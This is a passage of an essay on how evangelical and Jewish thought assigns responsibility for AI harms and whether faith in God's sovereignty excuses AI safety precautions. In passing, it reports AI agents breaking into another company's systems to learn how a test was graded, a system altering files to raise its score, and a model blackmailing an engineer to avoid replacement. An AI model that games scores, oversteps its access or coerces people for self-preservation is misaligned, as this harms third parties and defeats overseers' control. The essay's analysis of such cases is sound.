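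An article in the National Catholic Reporter places AI in an "uncomfortable middle ground between moral agents and nonmoral tools". It draws on theologians from Thomas Aquinas to Duns Scotus, who faced a similar question about God and the human beings he made. But the medieval theologians could blame the human sinner, who had a will. Evangelicals do not think a machine has a will, so they can blame only the people who made and used it.

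Even if Article 3 is true before God, a court needs to know which people are responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a problem of "many hands", in which an AI agent's action may depend on its developer's instructions, its user's request, the text it has generated, its software tools and other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. Its example is an AI system that trades shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. People who lost their savings this way would still have nobody to sue, even if a Christian can be certain that God knows who is accountable.

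### The ox and its owner

Biblical law contains a useful case of a dangerous thing that is neither guilty nor acting under orders. In Exodus 21:28–32, when an ox gores someone to death, the people must stone it and may not eat its meat, but the owner is not liable. If the ox has gored before, and the owner has been warned and has not kept it in, he must die too, unless he is allowed to pay a ransom.

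The owner's liability depends on what he knew about the ox's habits. The stoning of the ox looks like a punishment, and in Genesis 9:5 God says he will require a reckoning for human blood even from animals, but the owner can build a fence without deciding whether an ox can sin. He didn't misuse the animal, and he presumably wanted it to plough. An evangelical who accepts this law therefore accepts that someone can be liable for a harm he didn't intend or direct.

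According to Torah in Motion's *The Goring Ox* (2022), modern scholars think the case fascinated ancient jurists because an ox is property with a will but without human intelligence. An AI agent may have considerable intelligence but no will. That makes it harder to contain, but doesn't reduce the owner's duty.

Jewish scholars have applied these laws to AI. The fullest treatment is *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, by Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019). A committee of the Conservative movement approved this ruling on Jewish law by 18 votes to 0 in June 2019, about ten weeks after the evangelical statement appeared. Nevins starts from a Talmudic rule that someone who commits a crime on another person's behalf is liable for it himself. The rabbis made an exception for a courtyard that "acquires" stolen goods for its owner, because a courtyard has no obligations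 and cannot refuse. Nevins thinks current machines are like the courtyard, and writes that whipping a self-driving car for murder would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. He concludes that liability stays with the person who appointed the machine.

Nevins reached essentially the same position as Article 3 without relying on the image of God. But he adds that a machine may be more like an animal than a tool, and he cites a distinction from the medieval commentator Nahmanides. An animal under the yoke is "no more than a tool in the hands of an artisan", while a pack donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to its driver. Whether the animal is a tool depends on how closely someone controls it. By this standard, a program that corrects spelling while its user watches is a tool, and an agent that works through the user's files overnight is closer to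 the donkey.

Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, had used that distinction in 2018 to argue that passengers in self-driving cars should not be liable for freak accidents. This seems fair to passengers, who neither designed the car nor understand it. But applying the distinction to a manufacturer would reward the company for making its product harder to control. The warning in Exodus prevents this, because an owner who knows his ox is wild has to take more care.

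It can also be hard to decide which owner to blame. In *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* (2019), Nevins retells a Talmudic case about a chicken that does damage with a string caught on its foot. The chicken and the string may have different owners, and liability depends largely on whether somebody tied them together. An AI company that sells a model is like the chicken's owner, and a business that connects the model to its bank account is like the person who tied on the string. Nevins says he doesn't yet know how to divide the blame for a self-driving car, but he thinks people who design or use technology should take responsibility "even for actions that appear beyond their control".

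Exodus is more lenient than Article 3 about a first goring. The ox's owner loses a valuable animal but isn't liable for the death, whereas Article 3 makes no exception for harm that nobody could have expected. Its signers could defend this by pointing out that engineers make AI systems and choose how to train them, while a farmer doesn't make his ox. A software company also has less excuse for ignoring a warning. One ox's goring shows little about other oxen, but copies of an AI model are identical, so when one copy does something dangerous, its owner has a warning about all of them.

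### Classifying the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face was not misuse, because nobody chose the target. OpenAI did have its agents work on breaking into computers, but testing dangerous skills is not in itself misuse, just as teaching locksmiths to pick locks is not burglary.

Whether OpenAI was negligent in believing that its agents were isolated depends on what the company had reason to know and how well it checked. The equivalent question in Exodus is whether the ox had gored before. For years, researchers had described systems that interfere with their own scoring, so OpenAI had at least a general warning. Any company that runs a similar test after July 2026 has a much more specific warning.

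If METR is right that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was graded, the attack also fits the definition of misalignment, because nobody had asked them to find that out by breaking into another company. Misalignment concerns what the agents pursued, so OpenAI could also have been negligent if it took too little care, just as a farmer can be negligent in leaving a gate open for a wild ox.

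All three labels can apply at once. Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* describes a hypothetical AI agent that breaks into IRS computers and alters someone's tax return, leaving him with a large bill. Suppose a fraudster had told the agent to reduce his own tax, and it moved the debt to a stranger so that the totals would still match. The fraudster misused the agent, the agent did something he had not asked for, and the company that sold it may have been negligent. If investigators did nothing more than arrest the fraudster, the same agent would still be on sale.

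### The best case for calling AI a tool

Defenders of the tool framing have a good reason to distrust talk about what machines want, because it can excuse the people who built them. When a company says that "the AI" made a mistake, it doesn't mention its managers. Much of the press coverage of July had agents as the subject, and a reader could finish an article without wondering who had approved the test.

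The courts have seen similar evasions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, as Sarma recounts, lawyers filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. They had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it said they were. If they had thought of it as a tool, they would have looked the cases up. In another lawsuit, plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny claims for care and override the judgement of patients' doctors. If so, someone at the company decided to rely on it, and Christians who keep asking who that was are helping the patients.

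People can evade responsibility in the same way without treating the machine as an agent. A manager can call a program "only a tool" and suggest that whatever went wrong must have been the customer's fault. The gun industry has long used a version of this argument. Tracing the harm back to the people who could have prevented it matters more than what the program is called.

Describing a system's goals accurately can also strengthen the case against its builders. A man who says "my dog bites" admits that he knew of the danger, and his neighbours will want to know why he left the gate open. Similarly, a company that writes in its own test report that a model alters files to raise its score can no longer say that the behaviour was unforeseeable. If lawyers and pastors refuse to discuss what the model was trying to achieve, they will find it harder to show what the company knew.

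So evangelicals can keep holding people accountable, as the tool framing does, and still describe machines as pursuing goals. They would have to mention both what the machine did and who was responsible for it each time, which makes for longer, clumsier headlines such as "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI failed to contain them."

### Whether minds are computable

A different argument would rule out some of the dangers if it succeeded. David Watts was questioning what machines can do when he told Evangelicals Now that belief in inevitable superintelligence rests on a materialist worldview. People who make such remarks usually reason that human minds are more than matter and that part of what minds do is not computation. They add that computers can only compute and that a superintelligence would have to do everything minds do, and they conclude that no computer will ever be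 one.

Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, has defended a detailed version of this view. He has directed the centre behind Mind Matters, the website that welcomed the 2019 statement. In *Non-Computable You* (2022), he argues that creativity, understanding and conscious experience cannot be reduced to algorithms, the step-by-step procedures a computer can follow. In a related complaint on Mind Matters in 2019, Jay Richards wrote that if a human being is just a machine, it isn't clear what we would mean by calling some intelligence "artificial".

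Part of this has a firm mathematical basis. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. So there are well-defined problems that no computer can solve in general. But this separates people from computers only if people can solve them, and nobody has shown that anyone can solve this one for every program.

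The physicist Roger Penrose tried to fill that gap with a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so her mind must be doing more than following those rules. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and that she would have no way of knowing this for rules as complicated as the workings of her own brain.

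These arguments may still be right about consciousness, and no benchmark is likely to settle that question. The claim that machines cannot match human *performance* is easier to test, and mathematics is a fair test because Penrose chose it. When the research group Epoch AI launched its hardest set of mathematics problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set in September 2026.

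Marks could reply that people wrote the problems and built the machine, and that it understood none of its answers. He could also point to weaker results in open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that AI agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. So machines may still lack something that good scientists have. But the mathematics results are strong evidence against the view that non-computable insight would keep machines well behind people in difficult reasoning.

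Most of the danger would remain even if superintelligence were proved impossible. The system that altered its score needed only to compare a few numbers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent. A machine that lacks creativity and understanding in Marks's sense could still be very good at finding passwords.

People who are not materialists can also expect very capable machines. The 2019 signers believed that human beings are much more than matter, and they predicted that AI would far surpass many human abilities. Watts could reasonably deny that superintelligence is *inevitable*, since people could decide not to build it or try and fail, but that is no reason to think they cannot succeed.

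### Four remedies

If every AI harm is misuse, the remedy is better users. Churches know how to teach honesty and self-control, and companies can refuse to sell dangerous tools to people who might abuse them. These measures would help with fraud, fake images and sermons written by chatbots. They would do nothing about the system that altered its own score, because no user was involved. Virtue matters there too, but in the engineers, who must be willing to tell their managers when an impressive result is false.

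Someone who thinks mainly about negligence will want developers to pay for the damage, but under the ordinary rules of American law a victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* argues that neither negligence nor product liability is adequate for machines whose actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. Strict liability avoids the problem by making the company pay however careful it was. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* compares this to the common law on wild animals. If a farmer's pet wolf escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens, the farmer must pay for them even if the wolf had always been tame.

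*Liability for robots I* assesses the legal problems that robot accidents raise, and its companion paper proposes combining negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers, so that everyone involved has a reason to prevent accidents. A company that must pay for unexpected harm has a good reason to look for the risks early. But it cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and money cannot compensate people who have died. Liability is therefore better suited to a robot dog than to a system that might disable a country's hospitals.

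Testing before release is the natural response to misalignment, since it examines the system's behaviour as well as its makers' intentions. But tests may miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. If a system cheats in one run out of a thousand, engineers who watch a hundred independent runs have about a 90% chance of seeing no cheating. Customers might then run the released system a million times, and it would cheat in about a thousand of those runs. A system that keeps learning in use, like Matthias's lift, may also come to behave differently after the test. And a system that pursues high scores may behave well in the test only because good behaviour earns high scores there.

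A halt makes sense to someone who thinks that testing cannot yet detect the problem and that the damage might be too great to repair. Matthias dismissed giving up learning machines as unrealistic, but he was thinking of lifts, traffic control and medical diagnosis. The British parliamentarians who want to prohibit superintelligence are not asking anyone to give those up. But a halt has serious drawbacks. It would delay any cures a more capable system might have found, and it would need enforcement against companies and governments that would rather continue.

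These remedies can work together, and an owner in ancient Israel would have recognised most of them. He could train his ox, watch it for signs of temper, compensate his neighbours and keep it behind a fence. If no fence could hold the ox, a promise to use it responsibly would not have been enough.

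## Whether God's sovereignty rules out an AI catastrophe

A believer who is sure that God will prevent an AI catastrophe has less reason to guard against one. Southern Baptists affirm God's control of history in all three of their main texts on AI. Article 12 of the 2019 statement, as quoted in Christianity Today, says that nothing people create can thwart God's plan or "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution quotes the denomination's confession, which teaches that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way". The Brentwood Statement, published by Lifeway Christian Resources, says that God controls the development of AI and "nothing will be created that surprises Him".

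None of these authors claims that AI could not destroy humanity, but other Christians do. In *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE, Wells agrees that the world will end but writes that the end is "just not going to come through the medium of AI". He explains that an AI system might pursue a flawed objective or resist shutdown, and he describes a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, told that it would be replaced, blackmailed an engineer over an affair the testers had invented. He still tells readers not to fear an AI apocalypse, because the end of the world is in the hands of Christ alone.

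Two religious publishers outside the evangelical mainstream reason similarly. United Church of God's *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Mankind?* says that "God will not allow us to destroy ourselves completely", and Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* predicts that he will step in when people are about to do so. Neither offers much reassurance about the years before he intervenes. The United Church of God expects death, famine and sickness on an unprecedented scale, much of it caused by people.

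### What the doctrine excludes

The best argument that human extinction is impossible comes from a former Catholic, who raised it as an objection in a comment on *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, an essay by a Catholic priest. He pointed out that in the creeds Christ returns to judge "the living and the dead". Paul also expects some believers to be alive on that day (1 Thessalonians 4:17). If people will be alive when Christ returns, humanity cannot die out first. The commenter concluded that Christians cannot take the risk of extinction seriously without giving up something central to their faith.

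Most evangelicals would accept his reading of Paul. But a few thousand survivors would fulfil the promise, so it is compatible with the death of nearly everyone now alive, and with the collapse of a country or of modern society.

Lasting subjection is also possible. Article 12 denies that anything will replace human beings as bearers of God's image, but people can bear God's image without being free, as the Israelites did when they were slaves in Egypt.

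The Brentwood drafters' sentence about surprise rules out even less. If God knows everything, the Black Death did not surprise him either, and it killed at least a third of Europe's people. Engineers can still be surprised, as the drafters recognise when they write that nobody can always foresee technology's consequences.

Wells also wrongly infers how the end will come from who decides it. He writes that it will come when, and only when, God determines. But even if God sets the date, he could still use something people had made, as he uses the Babylonian army to punish Judah in the Old Testament. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, notes that in Revelation 20 the nations gather for battle just before earth and heaven disappear, so destruction by human hands seems "a very live option". He also considers God's promise after Noah's flood, which some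 people take as a guarantee of survival, but that promise covers only destruction by water (Genesis 9:11).

The prophet Jeremiah warned against this kind of confidence. People in Jerusalem believed they were safe because God's temple stood in their city. Jeremiah told them not to trust in those "deceptive words" (Jeremiah 7:4), and the Babylonians later burned the temple down. God's larger plan survived, as the signers of Article 12 would expect, but many of the people who had relied on the temple died.

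The priest who wrote the essay doubts even the narrow claim that humanity must survive until Christ returns. Christians already believe that a person can fail to become what God wants, and the priest thinks the whole species could fail in the same way. He follows theologians who argue that the time of the end depends partly on what people do, and he asks what grounds believers have for presuming that Christ would return just in time to stop humanity from destroying itself. Evangelicals who believe that God has fixed the date will probably reject his view, but they can still accept that most of the danger remains.

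### Why trust in God does not replace precautions

Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, compares extinction with road accidents. A Christian may take comfort in believing that any accident has its place in God's plan, but she should still stop at red lights and check her brakes "just as carefully as everyone else". Trusting God with whatever happens is different from predicting that nothing bad will happen, and Riedener sees no reason why that should change when the danger is greater.

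He bases his argument on Thomas Aquinas, the medieval Catholic theologian, but most Protestants also believe that God usually works through ordinary means, including human care. In Acts 27 an angel promises Paul that everyone on his ship will survive a storm. When the sailors try to escape in the lifeboat, Paul tells the soldiers that unless these men stay, "you cannot be saved" (27:31). The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone gets ashore. The ship, which the promise did not cover, breaks up on a sandbar.

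Wells's own proof text supports the same conclusion. He quotes Luke 21:9, where Jesus tells his disciples not to be frightened by wars because the end will not come right away. Twelve verses later, Jesus tells people in Judea to flee to the mountains when they see armies around Jerusalem. He evidently thought people could be unafraid and still need to flee. An article from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, likewise says that "God is sovereign over robots too" but warns Christians against being reckless.

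*Christians and effective altruism*, a review of *All the Lives You Can Change*, raises a more difficult objection. The book introduces Protestants to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and suggests that God may save humanity from extinction through human work, as he used both Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery. The reviewer replies that if God will certainly prevent extinction, the work makes no difference, because humanity would have survived without it. The reviewer thinks Christians who work on AI should worry less about extinction and more about "values lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanent, and about people gradually losing power.

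The reviewer is right that someone who is certain humanity will survive cannot also claim to have ensured its survival. But the same precautions also affect how many people survive and how they live. A test that stops a company from releasing an uncontrollable system protects hospitals and banks as well as the species. The reviewer partly concedes this by imagining that God might allow civilisation to collapse because nothing else would stop a pandemic from killing everyone. In that case, anyone who prevented the pandemic would also have prevented the collapse.

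The review also contains a more optimistic argument about alignment. Christians believe that morality is a fact about the universe, so the reviewer thinks they should expect it to be easier to give AI the right goals. But a machine won't necessarily pursue the right answer just because one exists, just as evangelicals believe that everyone breaks God's law even though he has given it to them.

### Christian reasons to prevent extinction

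Riedener thinks Christians have three reasons of their own to prevent human extinction. God told people to be fruitful and multiply, and if they caused their own extinction, they would fail completely at that task. They would also probably have done so through pride, by overestimating their control over something they had made. And their extinction would remove the only creatures on earth that bear God's image.

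Riedener cites Aquinas's view that someone who kills by accident is in a sense guilty of homicide if he did not take due care. Riedener therefore treats avoiding extinction as a duty like the duty not to kill, which a person cannot fulfill by being generous to the poor instead.

Riedener isn't sure whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain something better if a superior machine intelligence replaced human beings. This question is easier for evangelicals. The signers of Article 12 deny that AI will ever equal human beings in worth, so on their view a galaxy full of intelligent machines would not make up for the loss of humanity. Their belief that people are worth more than machines therefore gives them more reason to worry about extinction.

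Yet at least one evangelical thinks this belief has had the opposite effect. Smith, a pastor with a doctorate from Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary, argues in a book reviewed by Kirkus Reviews that evangelical thinkers have failed to deal meaningfully with AI's "existential and anthropological risks". He says their assumptions about the image of God make it harder for them to join current debates about AI. He may be right about what has happened, since a theologian who is sure that no machine can become a person may lose interest in AI before considering what it can do.

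Wells sees the danger mainly in the human heart. He writes that it does not come from "some external existential threat of a rogue supercomputer", and he wants guardrails so that human sinfulness "does not run amok". He also quotes Christopher Watkin, who wrote for The Gospel Coalition that the real AI apocalypse is the exposure of our priorities and idols, not killer robots. Watkin is punning on the Greek word *apokalypsis*, which means an unveiling. But guardrails against wicked users would not have stopped the blackmail in Wells's own example, in which the model itself threatened an engineer who had committed adultery.

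Other Christian writers have been more receptive to warnings about machines. A reviewer for the Australian Christian radio station Hope 103.2 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, "reasonably argued" and said it was not science fiction. Christ and Pop Culture's *Will Humanity Face Extinction?* raises a different concern, that Christians who are confident in God's promises may seem callous to neighbours who don't share their confidence. It asks whether that confidence could instead encourage Christians to engage with the world's problems. WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI* makes a similar appeal, drawing on an essay by Jon Askonas of Catholic University, and says Christians are not "passive spectators of collapse".

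### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Evangelicals argued about human self-destruction long before AI. Christianity Today's *Has God Lost Control?* (1974) opens by describing a world where any place might become a battlefield, "subject to an annihilating holocaust", and notes that many people wondered whether God's absolute sovereignty still meant anything. It treats the weapons behind this threat as scientific achievements that people have perverted.

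In the 1980s, believers in God's sovereignty took opposite sides on nuclear policy. Billy Graham, the best-known evangelist in the world, had come to favour destroying all nuclear weapons by agreement, and in 1982 he spoke at a religious peace conference in Moscow. Jerry Falwell, the Baptist pastor who founded the Moral Majority, campaigned against a proposed freeze on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, largely because he thought it would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Both men preached that Christ would return, but they disagreed about the Soviet Union and how to deter it, which the doctrine of providence could not settle.

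An incident in September 1983 shows what providence working through people might look like. A Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and reported a false alarm. A Christian can thank God for that outcome and still want someone like Petrov on duty next time.

Climate change divided evangelicals more sharply. In 2006 more than eighty leaders, including the pastor Rick Warren, signed the Evangelical Climate Initiative's call to action. They accepted that human activity was warming the planet and argued that the poor would suffer most. They concluded that love of neighbour and the command to care for creation required a response, including federal limits on carbon emissions. The Cornwall Alliance, a conservative evangelical group, replied that God had designed the earth's systems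 to be resilient and self-correcting, and that he still sustained them. It added that restricting fossil fuels would make energy more expensive and keep poor people poor.

The Cornwall Alliance's argument from resilience does not apply well to AI, because it concerns things God made, and nobody thinks God designed a company's computer network to correct itself. Anyone adapting the argument would have to claim that human institutions reliably correct their own mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the evangelical doctrine of the Fall. The argument about cost applies much better, because poor people would also suffer if a halt to AI development delayed new medicines.

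### End-times belief and public policy

Critics of religion have suspected that belief in Christ's return makes people careless about the future. Torres (2017) warned that believers might ignore global dangers because they think God is in control, or even welcome them. Researchers have tested this suspicion, mostly in relation to climate change.

Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, used American survey data and found that people who believed in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support policies to curb global warming. Their explanation was that many climate policies impose costs now for benefits much later, and people who expect the world to end have less reason to accept those costs. According to Carter (2013), in *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, the survey asked whether respondents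 believed "that Jesus will return to Earth someday", and 56% of all respondents and 75% of Republicans said yes.

Carter, an evangelical writer, called the conclusion absurd. He objected that the question would count almost every Christian in history as an end-times believer, because the Nicene Creed has included Christ's return since at least 381. This is a good criticism of the measure, because someone who expects Christ in ten thousand years has plenty of reason to care about the climate in 2100, but "someday" groups her with someone who expects him within a year. The figure for Republicans suggests another difficulty, since Republicans were more sceptical about climate policy for reasons that had little to do with prophecy. Even a careful analysis may not completely separate a person's theology from the politics of the people around her.

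People can see the same event as both a sign of the end and a result of human action. Nature World News (2013) reports a survey by the Public Religion Research Institute in which 65% of white evangelical Protestants took the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the biblical end times. Among non-white Protestants, 75% saw it as both evidence of the end times and a result of climate change. A later review in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence linking end-times beliefs to climate attitudes "mixed". It mentions a study of young evangelicals who thought of the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than plain destruction.

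The most useful evidence on AI comes from a study by Matthew Billet and three colleagues, described in Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. They surveyed 1,409 American adults, nearly a third of whom thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers asked how soon the end would come, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one kind of global risk. The technological risks included unregulated AI.

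People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme measures to prevent them. Barker and Bearce's explanation predicts the opposite, since these people should have had the least reason to make sacrifices for the future. Participants who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme preventive measures, and evangelicals scored high on that belief. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism and religious fundamentalism, although a survey like this cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

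This does not show that evangelicals would oppose safety rules for AI. The "extreme" measures included martial law and spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem, and a person might reject both but still want companies to test their products. Only about a fifth of participants read about technology. The findings also give conflicting predictions for people who believe both that the end is near and that God will cause it, as many evangelicals do. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* adds that both religious and non-religious participants thought humans had an important role in the fate of the species.

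There are two reasons to expect less resistance to warnings about AI than to warnings about climate change. First, a believer who expects Christ to return in thirty years might see little point in protecting the coastline of 2100, but Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents concerned the following year. Second, American politics had already divided over climate change by 2013, whereas conservative Christians have been among those asking for restraint on AI. The ministers who wrote to Trump in 2025 admired him, and the Alabama Baptists who asked for patience in 2026 live in one of the most Republican states.

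The belief that God causes the end could carry over to AI more easily, especially where pastors connect AI with Revelation. In a focus group described in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a churchgoer called Julie said that she did not want polar bears to die, but their deaths were part of the world ending "like it's supposed to". Someone could say the same about a rogue AI system. But Julie was talking about a change that had been under way for decades, with no single person in charge of it, whereas an AI company's managers decide on a particular day whether to release a system or wait.
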